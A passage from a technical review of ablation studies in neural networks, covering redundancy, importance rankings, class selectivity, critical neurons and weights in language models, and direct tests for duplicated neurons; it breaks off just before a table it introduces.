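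Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much sooner as neurons were removed than networks trained on the true labels. They were also more sensitive to random noise added to all the neurons at once, so the effect was not limited to directions that line up with individual neurons. Morcos and colleagues propose that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so removing neurons at random is more likely to remove ones the network is using.

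The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Across 192 networks trained with different settings, the area under the removal curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. A network's accuracy can therefore stay level over a long stretch of random removal because of how it learned its task.

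The results with dropout fit the redundancy explanation better. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a large enough memorising network could survive dropout by storing the same information in several neurons, but that training would favour only as many copies as the dropout rate required. They trained digit classifiers with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Networks trained on random labels lost little accuracy until the share of neurons removed reached the dropout rate, but their accuracy began to fall soon afterwards.

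Copies of neurons would produce this curve. But Morcos and colleagues did not look for copies, and a network that spread its output margin over many different neurons could produce a similar curve.

### Later work on selectivity

Later studies disagreed about selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos report that Kanda and colleagues (2020) reproduced the original finding, and that Amjad and colleagues confirmed it when removing one neuron at a time but found selectivity beneficial when removing neurons cumulatively. Zhou and colleagues had found that removing a filter reduced accuracy on particular classes, though not always the filter's preferred class, and that gains in other classes often offset the loss.

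The damage from removing selective neurons also depends on what they are selective for. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that removing neurons tuned to edge orientation did more harm than removing neurons without such tuning. This result is compatible with the one on class selectivity because edge orientation is a much less abstract property of an image than its class.

Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation altogether by changing selectivity during training. They minimised

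$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the neurons. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

Leavitt and Morcos found that lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60% in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity about twentyfold and lose only 2 percentage points of accuracy. Even the smallest reward they tested for selectivity lowered accuracy. The same selectivity could have persisted in combinations of neurons, so they also searched for the most selective weighted combination in each layer. The selectivity of that combination fell too, except in the last two convolutional layers.

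This design accounts for duplication because the penalty applies to all the neurons together, including any selective duplicates. But it tests whether a network needs class-selective neurons to learn the task. A network that could have learned without such neurons may still depend on them if it learned with them.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes the corresponding limit of ablating single neurons, which can only measure the effect of losing a neuron from a network that was trained with it. It also mentions a follow-up study in which networks with lower selectivity were more robust to naturally occurring image corruption.

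The answer may depend on when in training the neuron is removed. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* finds that selective neurons appear in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then become rarer without disappearing. During that early phase, removing single neurons did cause damage, and penalising selectivity interfered with successful training. The selective neurons in a finished network may therefore be left over from early training. This would be a third explanation for why removing a high-scoring neuron can do no damage, besides duplication and a measure that never tracked function. It is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-18 that Leavitt and Morcos trained under a selectivity penalty, which ended up more accurate, unless the harm depends on the strength of the penalty or on the network.

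### Large weights and important weights

In the most recent study of this kind, Chen and colleagues tested single weights. They ranked the weights of LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 by absolute size and divided each ranking into tenths. They ran three experiments using CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 photographs in 100 classes.

In the first, which used CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the largest tenth of the weights were also in the tenth whose individual removal did the most damage, compared with 10% expected by chance. On Mini-ImageNet, the match was closer among the largest 1–2%. An additional test with LeNet on charts of futures prices gave an overlap of 42%, so the overlap can exceed 25%, though that network was right only about 55% of the time.

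Only the top tenth allows a clear comparison with chance. Under Chen and colleagues' published overlap formula, the values for the ten intervals should add up to 1,000%. The values in their table for the futures data add up to 129%, so they must come from a different calculation.

Noise may explain much of the low overlap, and Chen and colleagues consider their damage ranking more reliable for LeNet than for the ResNets. The test set has 6,000 images, so accuracy can't change by less than one image, or about 0.017 percentage points. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a very large number of them must tie in the damage ranking. Ties and noise pull the overlap toward 10%, so the true agreement between size and damage could be higher than 25%.

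The second experiment changed all the weights in one tenth together, either by adding or subtracting a fixed amount or by multiplying or dividing them. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Weights changed | Add | Subtract | Multiply | Divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tenth | 45.18 | 38.39 | 74.38 | 79.33 |
| Second-largest tenth | 14.70 | 17.01 | 5.10 | 3.89 |
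| Smallest tenth | 1.27 | 1.43 | 1.80 | 1.51 |
| Random tenth | 6.33 | 7.41 | 5.08 | 3.33 |

Multiplying or dividing changes large weights by larger amounts than small ones, so adding and subtracting give a fairer comparison. Even with adding and subtracting, changing the largest tenth of the weights did at least five times as much harm as changing a random tenth. The result was similar for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

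The results for Mini-ImageNet are less regular, and their units are doubtful. Chen and colleagues report that ResNet-18 lost up to 72 percentage points of accuracy, but the scale of their chart suggests that the intact network was only about 40% accurate, in which case it could not have lost that much.

The first two experiments are compatible, because a weight's size can be a good predictor of what happens when a million weights change together even if it only weakly predicts the effect of removing one. Many large weights might do the same job, so that no single one is needed, or each might make a contribution too small to distinguish from noise. The second experiment changes a whole tenth of the weights at a time, so it can't identify which large weights matter and doesn't support the abstract's statement that about a third of them have minimal impact.

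In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues set one tenth of the weights to zero, kept those weights at zero, and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. The ResNets never recovered from losing the largest tenth, as described earlier, while LeNet dropped markedly but stayed above the level of guessing. After losing any other tenth, the networks recovered, and some ended up better than before. (The abstract gives the lasting loss as 10–20%, which is far milder than the collapse reported for the ResNets.)

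The ResNets recovered almost fully from losing any narrower band of weights within the largest tenth, except the band around the top 0.1%. Large size alone therefore doesn't make a weight irreplaceable.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the failure to recover may partly reflect lost capacity. The number of weights removed can't be the reason, because each of the other tenths contained just as many. Another possibility, which they don't discuss, is that the critical band contained the learned scales of batch normalisation. These scales start at 1, far above most filter weights, and make up about 0.04% of the parameters of a standard ResNet-18 and 0.11% of those of a ResNet-50. If all of them were fixed at zero, the network would give the same output for every image, however the other weights were retrained. The original LeNet-5 has no such scales, which would fit its milder loss.

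This is only a conjecture. Chen and colleagues define the ranked weights as filter weights, which should exclude the scales, but repeating the experiment with the scales explicitly protected would settle the question. Until then, the band is weak evidence that a few filter weights do something the rest of the network can't relearn. They also report no variance estimates or significance tests. They stress that their conclusions concern single weights, so a filter with 2,304 weights could be indispensable even if removing any one of them had no noticeable effect.

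## Removing neurons from the top, from the bottom and at random

Removing a single neuron can't reveal a group of duplicates, but removing neurons cumulatively can, because performance has to fall once the last copy is gone. However, performance can stay level and then fall for other reasons, and most experiments that find this pattern don't rule them out.

### The Mars rover classifier

Lundstrom and colleagues wanted image classifiers small enough for a spacecraft's onboard computer and transparent enough for engineers to check. They trained AlexNet on rover photographs in five classes: close-up rock, distant landscape, drill hole, other rover part and sun. They used 1,132 images for training, 164 for validation and 153 for testing. The removal experiment used one of the two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons before AlexNet's output layer. They discarded the neurons that never responded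 to a training image, which left 3,894 to rank.

Their score applies integrated gradients to the loss. The path scales all the layer's outputs $t$ together from zero up to their actual values, and neuron $j$ gets

$$r_j = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,t_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L(\alpha t)}{\partial t_j}\, d\alpha\right],$$

where $L$ is the usual training loss and the average runs over the training images. A positive score means that the neuron lowers the loss. Using the loss rather than the class score gives a neuron more credit for helping when the network is unsure than for adding the same amount when it is already 95% confident. Most neurons scored close to zero, and a few scored much higher.

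They then set neurons to zero one at a time, in all three orders, and measured accuracy on the test images. Top-first removal did much more harm than random or bottom-first removal, though top-first accuracy held for a while before it dropped. They attributed the delay to robustness because accuracy was still high when bottom-first removal had left only the highest-ranked neurons.

This is a good argument against the faulty-score explanation, since neurons that classify well by themselves can't be insignificant, but it is a weaker argument for redundancy. Let $s$ be the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that suffice alone, and $d$ the largest number of top-ranked neurons the layer can lose before accuracy drops. The two-by-two test indicates redundancy only if the top $k$ neurons and the remaining neurons each suffice alone at the same $k$. If accuracy never rises as more neurons are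 removed, such a $k$ exists only when $s$ is no larger than $d$.

Suppose that $s$ is 400 and $d$ is 100. Accuracy would hold for the first 100 top-first removals, and the 400 neurons left after bottom-first removal would classify well. Both results fit the description of the Mars network. But the layer would fail without its top 400 neurons, so the rest of the layer would not duplicate them as a set. The delay before accuracy falls would come from some redundancy within the top 400, or from output margins that shrink before any answer changes. Lundstrom and colleagues plot the curves but don't report $s$ or $d$, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. The test set is also small. Each of its 153 images accounts for 0.65 percentage points of accuracy, so a slow decline could look flat.

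They also ranked neurons by their contribution to a single class. After they removed the top 400 neurons for drill holes, the network recognised no drill holes at all, but its accuracy on the other four classes was unaffected. They had to remove about 3,500 neurons before accuracy on other rover parts began to decline. At that point the network still performed well on the remaining three classes, so the few hundred neurons ranked lowest for drill holes were enough for those classes.

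The 400 neurons are a necessary set for drill holes, but this test is easier to pass than it looks. The ranking selects neurons that raise the drill-hole score, so removing them lowers that score until another class scores higher. Subtracting a large constant from the drill-hole output would have the same effect without removing any information about drill holes from the layer. The remaining 3,494 neurons may still respond differently to drill holes even though the network no longer classifies them as drill holes.

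In another experiment, they pruned three layers together, starting from the bottom of each ranking. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 79.3% with half of each layer removed, and to 56.7% with 95% removed. The remaining top-ranked neurons were therefore not enough to maintain accuracy without retraining, but retraining the network with 95% of each layer still switched off brought accuracy back to 88.9%.

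These accuracy figures are inconsistent. The starting 91.6% is the accuracy on the training images, while the unpruned network scored 84.2% on the test images. Lundstrom and colleagues report 88.9% in one place and 95.3% on the test set in another for the network retrained after 95% removal. The higher figure would make the pruned network 11 points more accurate than the original.

### One layer that needs 70 neurons and one with a surplus

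Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks on three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). For each set, they tried two activation functions and four training schemes: no regularisation, a penalty on large weights, dropout, and dropout with batch normalisation. They trained each combination from 50 random starting points, or 35 for CIFAR-10, and averaged the results to reduce the role of chance.

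They reduced each neuron's output to "on" or "off" and computed its entropy, its mutual information with the class, and a form of class selectivity,

$$\max_y\; D\big(P_{T\mid Y=y}\,\|\,P_T\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far the neuron's on-off pattern for class $y$ departs from its pattern over all images. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. A neuron that is on for exactly one class has a selectivity of 3.3 bits but mutual information of only 0.47 bits. If it is on for exactly five classes, both are 1 bit. The two scores can therefore rank the same neurons in opposite orders.

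The CIFAR-10 network had four hidden layers, of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. In the third layer, only about 70 neurons carried any information about the class. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, while removing the other 180 had a negligible effect. A sound ranking should identify neurons that, like these 70, are both necessary and sufficient for classification.

However, Amjad and colleagues infer that the other 180 neurons were inactive. A neuron whose output never changes can't help tell images apart, so any score that separates active neurons from inactive ones would pass this test. The result also doesn't show whether some of the 70 duplicate each other, because the test removes or keeps all 70 together.

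In the fourth layer, the 100 highest-scored neurons were enough for full performance, but about 250 had to be removed before the network lost all ability to classify. Amjad and colleagues interpret this as high redundancy. This is better evidence than the Mars curves because it shows that the neurons ranked below the top 100 can do some classifying by themselves. But retaining some ability to classify is a much lower standard than retaining full performance. For the layer to be redundant at $k = 100$, it would have to perform about as well without its top 100 neurons, and the two numbers don't show that it did.

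Averaging across the 35 networks can also hide abrupt failures. If some networks fail abruptly after 200 removals and others after 300, the average curve slopes gently between those points, although no single network behaves that way.

In two other layers, the second of the digit network and the first of the CIFAR-10 network, ranked removal differed little from random removal. We can learn little about the cause from the removal curves alone. Amjad and colleagues suspect redundancy in the digit network, because each second-layer neuron is highly informative about the class. They suspect synergy in the CIFAR-10 layer, because its neurons vary a great deal but are individually uninformative about the class. Both guesses are reasonable, but neurons that vary for reasons unrelated to the class would also have high entropy and low mutual information. They didn't measure how informative groups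 of neurons are jointly.

### How pooling layers reverses a ranking

Two of the scores that Amjad and colleagues tested were useful within single layers of a ReLU network but looked like poor guides when used to rank neurons from all layers together. The clearest case was the digit network trained with dropout, where removing the neurons with the lowest mutual information did far more damage than removing neurons at random.

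The reversal happens because the layers differ both in their neurons' scores and in how much damage removing those neurons does. First-layer neurons detect general features, which the second layer combines into features that distinguish the classes. With dropout, most first-layer neurons had lower mutual information than any neuron in the second layer, so removing neurons from the bottom of the combined list emptied the first layer before reaching the second. All the information about the image has to pass through the first layer, so accuracy fell quickly as the number removed approached 100, the size of that layer. Removing 100 neurons at random would leave about 50 in each layer.

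Four neurons are enough to show the effect.

| Neuron | Layer | Score | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | First | 0.1 | 8 |
| Q | First | 0.2 | 12 |
| R | Second | 0.5 | 1 |
| S | Second | 0.6 | 3 |

Within each layer, removing the neuron with the higher score does more damage, so the rank correlation is +1. Across all four neurons, it is −0.6. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

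Ranking neurons from all layers in one list can also produce the disputed observation. Removing the top neurons first then starts with the second layer, where the scores are highest. If that layer has neurons to spare, accuracy stays level for a long time because scores are wrongly compared between layers, even though they order the neurons correctly within each layer.

There is a separate reason to expect more duplication in later layers. The average information per neuron rises from the first layer to the second, but the information in the whole layer can't rise, because the second layer receives everything it knows about the image from the first. For a layer with joint output $T$, the difference

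$$\sum_j I(T_j;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

compares what the neurons reveal separately with what they reveal together. Both hidden layers of the digit network have 100 neurons, so this difference must be larger in the second. It equals redundancy minus synergy, however, so a drop in synergy would raise it too.

Amjad and colleagues use Simpson's paradox to reconcile their results with the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found between selectivity and damage. The paradox can explain only part of the disagreement, because most of that correlation came from the early layers, not from comparisons between layers.

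Ranking each layer separately doesn't always help either. The scores were weak guides in networks with sigmoid activations or batch normalisation. In the second layer of the clothing network, removing the least selective neurons did more harm than removing neurons at random.

### Same algorithm, different tolerance

The modular-addition networks of Sager and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison, because the task and the learned algorithm stay the same while the spread of the computation changes. They measure that spread with an effective number of neurons,

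$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

where $a_j$ is the norm of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights. If all $n$ norms are equal, this gives $n$, and if only one is above zero, it gives 1. In a layer of 256 neurons, the concentrated networks had about 154 effective neurons and the distributed ones about 254.

As described earlier, the distributed networks withstood random and norm-ranked removal better than the concentrated ones. A third procedure, greedy deletion, doesn't depend on norms. At each step, it tests the removal of each remaining neuron separately and deletes the one whose removal lowers test accuracy most. Accuracy fell below 50% after about 23 deletions in the concentrated networks and 61 in the distributed ones. Networks trained with two milder versions of the modified method took 43 and 59 deletions to fall below 50%.

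Greedy deletion seems to reach the vital neurons sooner than ranking by norm does. The area under the norm-ranked curve matches a sudden collapse after about 68 removals in the concentrated network and about 122 in the distributed one. The conversion is rough because the real curves slope, but it suggests that ranking by norm needs two or three times as many removals as greedy deletion. Part of the delay under norm-ranked removal may therefore come from the score. Redundancy could also contribute, because greedy deletion rechecks the remaining neurons after each step and can remove all of a group of duplicates that a fixed list reaches late.

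The norm's weakness is clearest when the aim is to keep as few neurons as possible. Sager and colleagues trained wider networks, with 2,048 neurons in the layer, and pruned them in two ways. The first method removed neurons with the smallest norms first. The second repeatedly removed the neuron whose absence raised the training error least. The table gives the average number of neurons left just before test accuracy fell below 95%.

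| Network | Effective neurons | Left when pruning by norm | Left when pruning greedily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 332 | 143 | 73 |
| Distributed | 2,046 | 1,692 | 171 |

In the distributed network, a set of 171 neurons was enough, but pruning by norm required keeping almost ten times as many. When the norms are nearly equal, their order gives little indication of which neurons are needed for the computation. A wide distributed network can therefore have a large surplus of neurons and still be ranked poorly by norm. Sager and colleagues didn't test how the network performs without the 171, so their result doesn't show whether the surplus neurons are duplicates.

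They also checked whether the tolerance comes from the modified training method. They trained other networks with the learning signal unchanged, but rescaled the outgoing weights after every update to make their norms almost equal. These networks withstood random removal equally well, with an area under the curve of 0.777 for both methods, and greedy deletion took about 69 neurons instead of 67. In this task, tolerance seems to depend on how evenly the outgoing weights are distributed, regardless of which method produced that distribution.

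### Networks with few connections

A network can have many parts it doesn't need and still collapse suddenly. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (Sulyok, Palla and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers with three layers of 1,000 neurons each and only 1% of the possible connections into them. These layers have about 28,000 weights, or roughly nine incoming weights per neuron. After every pass through the training data, the method deleted a fraction of the weakest weights and added the same number of new ones elsewhere.

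They then removed weights from the trained networks without retraining, on four image datasets, and averaged over 32 networks.

| Order of removal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Largest weights first | Almost vertical drop, reaching its minimum after 1–5% of the weights |
| Random | Steady decline from the start, reaching its minimum at about 80% |
| Smallest weights first | Only a minor decrease in some cases even at 80%, then a steep fall |

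In their discussion, Sulyok and colleagues give the first range as 3–10%. These networks could lose up to about four fifths of their weights from the bottom of the ranking without a critical loss of accuracy, but not a twentieth from the top. The many small weights were dispensable because they did little, not because they duplicated the large ones.

The shrinking signal described earlier could explain part of this collapse, but another of their tests suggests that scale isn't the whole explanation. They swapped the values of similarly sized weights within the same layer, which leaves the layer's total weight unchanged, and accuracy still fell very fast.

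These percentages refer to weights, not neurons. Five per cent of the weights is about 1,400, enough to remove one incoming weight from almost half of the 3,000 neurons. Removing 5% of the neurons would leave the other 95% with all their incoming weights from surviving neurons.

### Language models that fail after a few removals

The most extreme collapses occur in language models. Qin and colleagues raised perplexity at least tenfold in each of 21 models by silencing between 3 and 45 neurons. For some models, the number of neurons needed depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In Qwen2.5-32B, silencing 45 neurons raised perplexity from 7.4 to 101, but silencing even 1,000 did not raise it a hundredfold. In Gemma-7B, the choice of threshold made no difference.

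Most of the critical neurons were at the outputs of feed-forward blocks, usually in layers near the beginning or end of the model. Neurons elsewhere in these blocks were much less critical. In Llama-3.2-1B, silencing the 1,000 top-ranked neurons in the earlier parts of the blocks raised perplexity from about 18 to 307, while silencing four critical neurons raised it to more than 1.5 million.

Qin and colleagues also silenced every combination of those four neurons and did the same for the four they found in Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the resulting perplexity.

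| Critical neurons silenced | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The numbers fit redundancy better than their description of the four as a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends on the others. If every neuron depended on the other three, losing one would break the circuit, but any one of the four is enough to prevent the collapse. A and A′ in the three-neuron layer show the same pattern. The four neurons aren't exact copies, since perplexity rises slightly with each loss, and the remaining neurons or later layers might also be compensating. Comparing the outputs of the four neurons would help to decide, but the experiment measured only perplexity.

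On this reading, the curve stays level for the first two or three neurons removed before it collapses. This level stretch isn't visible when the horizontal axis shows the share of all neurons in the model.

Other rankings missed the critical neurons. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues silenced up to 1,000 neurons ranked by the size of their activity or gradients. Perplexity rose only modestly, whereas silencing three to seven neurons chosen by their own ranking disabled the same models. Seen alone, the gradient-ranked curve might therefore wrongly suggest that the models were robust.

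Redundancy may be why the gradient score failed, since neurons that can replace one another can all have gradients close to zero, as in the earlier example of $\min(1,\ t_A + t_{A'})$. Both explanations could then contribute to a flat curve, because duplication among the critical neurons would cause a gradient score to misjudge them. This remains a conjecture for the largest models, since the tests of every combination used the two small ones.

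Single weights can be just as critical. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) took five language models and, in each, set to zero between one and six weights that earlier work had identified from extreme spikes in activity. Perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in every model. In Mistral-7B, removing one weight made perplexity diverge and reduced accuracy on a four-choice science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing.

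In five other models, removing the two largest weights instead had no measurable effect. Size alone did not predict which weights mattered. Removing the top weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no measurable effect, even though they were larger than those in OLMo-1B, one of the models that collapsed.

The two methods of choosing weights were tested mainly on different models, so ranking by size may have picked the wrong weights, or these five models may have no weights of this kind. Qin and colleagues disabled the same Qwen2.5-1.5B model by silencing 11 neurons, so it depends on a very small set of units that ranking weights by size did not reveal. This doesn't prove that the model contains a critical single weight, because silencing a neuron removes the effect of many weights together.

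Here too, whether a collapse is visible can depend on the measure. In OLMo-7B, removing two weights raised perplexity about 4,400-fold, but accuracy on the science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Subramanian and colleagues explain that a badly damaged model can still rank four fixed answers fairly well. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* reports that in the image-and-text model InstructBLIP, by contrast, perplexity rose only modestly over the first 1,100 masking steps, while a score for how well the text matched the image fell from 30 to 20.

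### Which networks hold up and which collapse

The table shows how many top-ranked neurons each network could lose before it failed. For modular addition, failure means accuracy below 50%; for CIFAR-10, no remaining ability to classify; for the sparse networks, minimum accuracy; and for the language models, at least a tenfold rise in perplexity.

| Network | Ranking | Removed at failure |
|---|---|---|
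| Modular addition, concentrated | Greedy | 23 of 256 neurons (9%) |
| Modular addition, distributed | Greedy | 61 of 256 neurons (24%) |
| CIFAR-10, third hidden layer | Information and selectivity | About 70 of 250 neurons (28%) |
| CIFAR-10, fourth hidden layer | Information and selectivity | About 250 of 500 neurons (50%) |
| Sparse image classifiers | Weight size | 1–5% of weights |
| Language models | Change in output under noise | 3–45 neurons |

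Accuracy tends to stay level through more removals when the layers are wide, fully connected and late in the network, when the task is easy, and when training spreads the computation over many neurons. The Mars classifier fits this description, with thousands of neurons for five classes and dropout after each fully connected layer. Accuracy tends to collapse early when all the information must pass through the pruned layer, when the removed units feed every later layer, or when training concentrates the computation in a few neurons or weights.

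Most of these comparisons are between networks that differ in many ways at once. Sager and colleagues have the strongest evidence for any single condition, because they changed how evenly the computation was spread while keeping the task, data and algorithm the same. However, their networks were small, and the language models may collapse for reasons that don't apply to modular addition.

The number of low-ranked neurons a network can lose poorly predicts how it will respond to losing its top-ranked ones. The concentrated modular-addition networks could lose far more neurons than the distributed ones when the lowest-ranked were removed first, but they failed sooner when the top-ranked were removed first. The sparse classifiers showed the same pattern. In both cases, the easily pruned neurons or weights contributed little, so they couldn't replace the important ones.

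If other tests show that a network relies on a small set of neurons, a good ranking should place those neurons near the top, and removing neurons from the top should soon lower accuracy. If accuracy instead stays level for a long stretch, this suggests that the importance score is faulty. In a network that spreads its computation across many neurons, the same result is compatible with a good score, and deciding whether the neurons are duplicates requires comparing what they compute.

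## Measuring duplication directly

Several tests compare neurons directly, without an importance ranking. They have to distinguish duplicated information from duplicated effect. If two neurons carry the same information, the next layer could work with either, though perhaps only after its weights change. Pruning can remove either neuron without adjusting the rest of the network if the two have the same effect.

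### Correlation and linear dependence

The test that needs the least computation is to run the network over a sample of data, record each neuron's output, and compute the correlation between every pair. A correlation of 1 or −1 means one output is a multiple of the other plus a constant. Like the search for similar pairs in merging, this test misses duplication that appears only in larger groups. For example, a neuron that adds up ten independent, equally variable neurons has a correlation of only 0.32 with each of them.

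A test for linear dependence catches such groups. Let $A$ be a table of outputs with one row per example and one column per neuron, and let $W$ hold the layer's outgoing weights, so that the next layer receives $AW$. If some columns are weighted sums of the others, the network can keep only the independent columns $A'$ and use new outgoing weights $W'$ chosen so that

$$A'W' = AW.$$

The next layer then receives exactly what it received before, from fewer neurons.

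Perfectly correlated neurons can still have different effects. Suppose A and A′ always have the same output, but A feeds only the "cat" score and A′ only the "dog" score. Removing A damages the recognition of cats, and A′ can't compensate unless someone connects it to the "cat" score. Neurons with zero correlation can also be redundant. Suppose one neuron outputs −2, −1, 1 or 2 equally often, and another outputs the absolute value of the first neuron's output. Their correlation is zero, but a later layer that needs only the absolute value can get it from either neuron.

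### Units that can be removed and units that can be replaced

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes prunable units from redundant ones. A unit is prunable if removing it does not significantly change the network's output. It is redundant if its activity is a linear combination of the activity of other units in the same layer. This definition is narrower than redundancy in general because it covers only linear relations within one layer.

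They prove by construction that a network can have more of either kind without having more of the other. The construction starts with a narrow network whose last hidden layer has outputs $u$ and outgoing weights $\theta$, so the final output is $\theta^\top u$. The table shows three ways to double that layer without changing the output, where $v$ stands for new units whose activity is unrelated to $u$ and to one another, and $b$ is a large constant.

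| Outputs of the doubled layer | Outgoing weights | What the doubling adds |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $u$ | $\theta$ and 0 | Units both prunable and redundant |
| $u$ and $v$ | $\theta$ and 0 | Prunable units only |
| $u$ and $u$ | $\tfrac12(\theta+b)$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-b)$ | Redundant units only |

The units $v$ in the second row can be removed because the next layer doesn't use their output, not because other units duplicate them. The third row is the balanced-weights case. With $\theta = 2$ and $b = 100$, one copy has an outgoing weight of 51 and the other −49. When both output 1, the total is 2, as in the narrow network. Removing the second copy changes the total to 51, and removing the first changes it to −49. Yet either copy alone can replace the pair if its outgoing weight is set to 2.

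A network built this way would fail as soon as it lost one of these neurons, even though each has an exact copy. An immediate collapse under top-first removal therefore shows that the network, with its current weights, needs the top neurons, but it doesn't prove that they carry unique information.

### How the two kinds grow with width

Casper and colleagues trained networks at up to five widths, from a quarter of the standard width to four times it, and estimated how many units were prunable and how many were redundant. To measure prunability, they silenced random units until 20% of the network's predictions on test images had changed. This is a loose standard. They also treated every position in a convolutional filter's map as a separate unit, so the results don't show how many whole filters a network can lose. To measure redundancy, they used principal component analysis, which finds the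 uncorrelated combinations of outputs that account for the most variance. If 100 components account for 95% of the variance in a layer of 400 units, 300 units count as redundant.

They report the growth as a gain $g$, the average factor by which the number of such units rises when the width doubles. In an untrained network with random weights, the expected gain is 2, so the share of these units stays constant. In trained networks, the gain was above 2 for both kinds, except for redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet-56 networks trained on random labels. Suppose 100 of a layer's 400 units are redundant and the gain is 2.5. Doubling the width gives 250 redundant units out of 800, so their share rises from 25% to 31%, while the number of other units still grows from 300 to 550. Casper and colleagues also found that the number of other units kept increasing, but more slowly.

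The balance between the two kinds depended on the random initial weights. One comparison used AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10 with two common initialization schemes, Glorot and He, which differ in the variance of the initial weights (He's is twice Glorot's when a layer has equal numbers of incoming and outgoing connections). Under one scheme, wider networks tolerated random removal of units much better, while correlations between units rose only slightly. Under the other, correlations rose a lot and tolerance to removal improved much less. Wider networks stayed accurate under both schemes. In small networks trained on artificial data with 10,000 inputs, the smallest initial weights produced the most redundancy, but with 10 inputs the initial variance made little difference.

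Networks that had memorised random labels also became more redundant as they were made wider, so this kind of duplication isn't a sign that a network has learned something general.

Principal components that cover 95% of the variance in a layer may preserve less than 95% of what the layer does. In the balanced-weights example, suppose the second copy outputs 1.01 on some image instead of 1. The total is then 51 − 49.49 = 1.51. A network that treats the copies as identical and keeps only the first, with a weight of 2, gives 2, which is about a third too high, even though the copies differ by only 1%. The effect of a small unexplained remainder depends on the outgoing weights, which principal component analysis of the activity doesn't use.

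### Random subsets with the original weights

Another test is to keep a random subset of a layer's neurons, silence the rest, and measure how well the network still works. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) did this in the last hidden layer of image classifiers, using 500 random subsets of each size and no retraining. The table shows roughly how many neurons were enough to keep accuracy on the training images near 100%.

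| Task | Neurons in the layer | Random neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digit | 512 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1,024 | 200 |

On new images, the error kept falling as the subset grew beyond this size, following

$$\text{error} - \text{error}_\infty \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{w}},$$

where $w$ is the number of neurons kept and $\text{error}_\infty$ is the error of 20 of the widest networks averaged together. Four times as many neurons therefore halve the excess error. Averaging independent measurements of one quantity reduces their error at the same rate, and Doimo and colleagues conclude that the extra neurons repeat features the layer already has, with independent noise. Beyond the critical size, a subset performed about as well as a complete network with a last layer of that size. For CIFAR-10, complete networks with 128 and 512 neurons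 in that layer reached 95.2% and 96.1%, so losing three quarters of the wide layer at random should cost about one percentage point.

Level accuracy alone wouldn't establish duplication, since accuracy can also stay level after half the neurons are removed when each neuron detects a different detail. Doimo and colleagues therefore also used a linear formula to predict the full layer's outputs from the subset. Above the critical size, the prediction was almost perfect, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. This is much stronger evidence of duplicated information than level accuracy, because the subset could not have predicted the rest if the neurons had detected unrelated details.

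The duplication appeared only in networks that fit their training images perfectly and were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Wide networks trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay did not show it. ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet did not show it either, even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer. At that width, the network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and a random 4,096 neurons could not reconstruct the other neurons. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network also did not produce duplication, but when the earlier layers were wide and the last had just 128 neurons, 16 random ones were enough to fit the training images.

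Casper and colleagues found that weight decay had only a modest effect on their counts. Both results can be right, because covering 95% of the variance is a weaker requirement than reconstructing the layer so that only uncorrelated errors remain.

A layer that survives random removal of neurons can still fail when they are removed in order of importance. Suppose that 20 of a layer's 512 neurons carry some vital feature, and any one of them is enough. If a random fifth of the layer is kept, it will include at least one of them about 99% of the time. But duplicates tend to score alike, so a ranking can put all 20 at the top, and removing the highest-ranked neurons first would then eliminate the feature after 20 removals.

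### Random subsets with new weights

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tested whether randomly chosen neurons carry enough information for a new task. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, and trained a linear classifier on them for a different set of images. With 20% of the 2,048 neurons in a ResNet-50's last hidden layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of the whole layer's accuracy.

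The table gives the share of neurons that could be discarded at random while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy. Flowers has 102 classes and Pets has 37.

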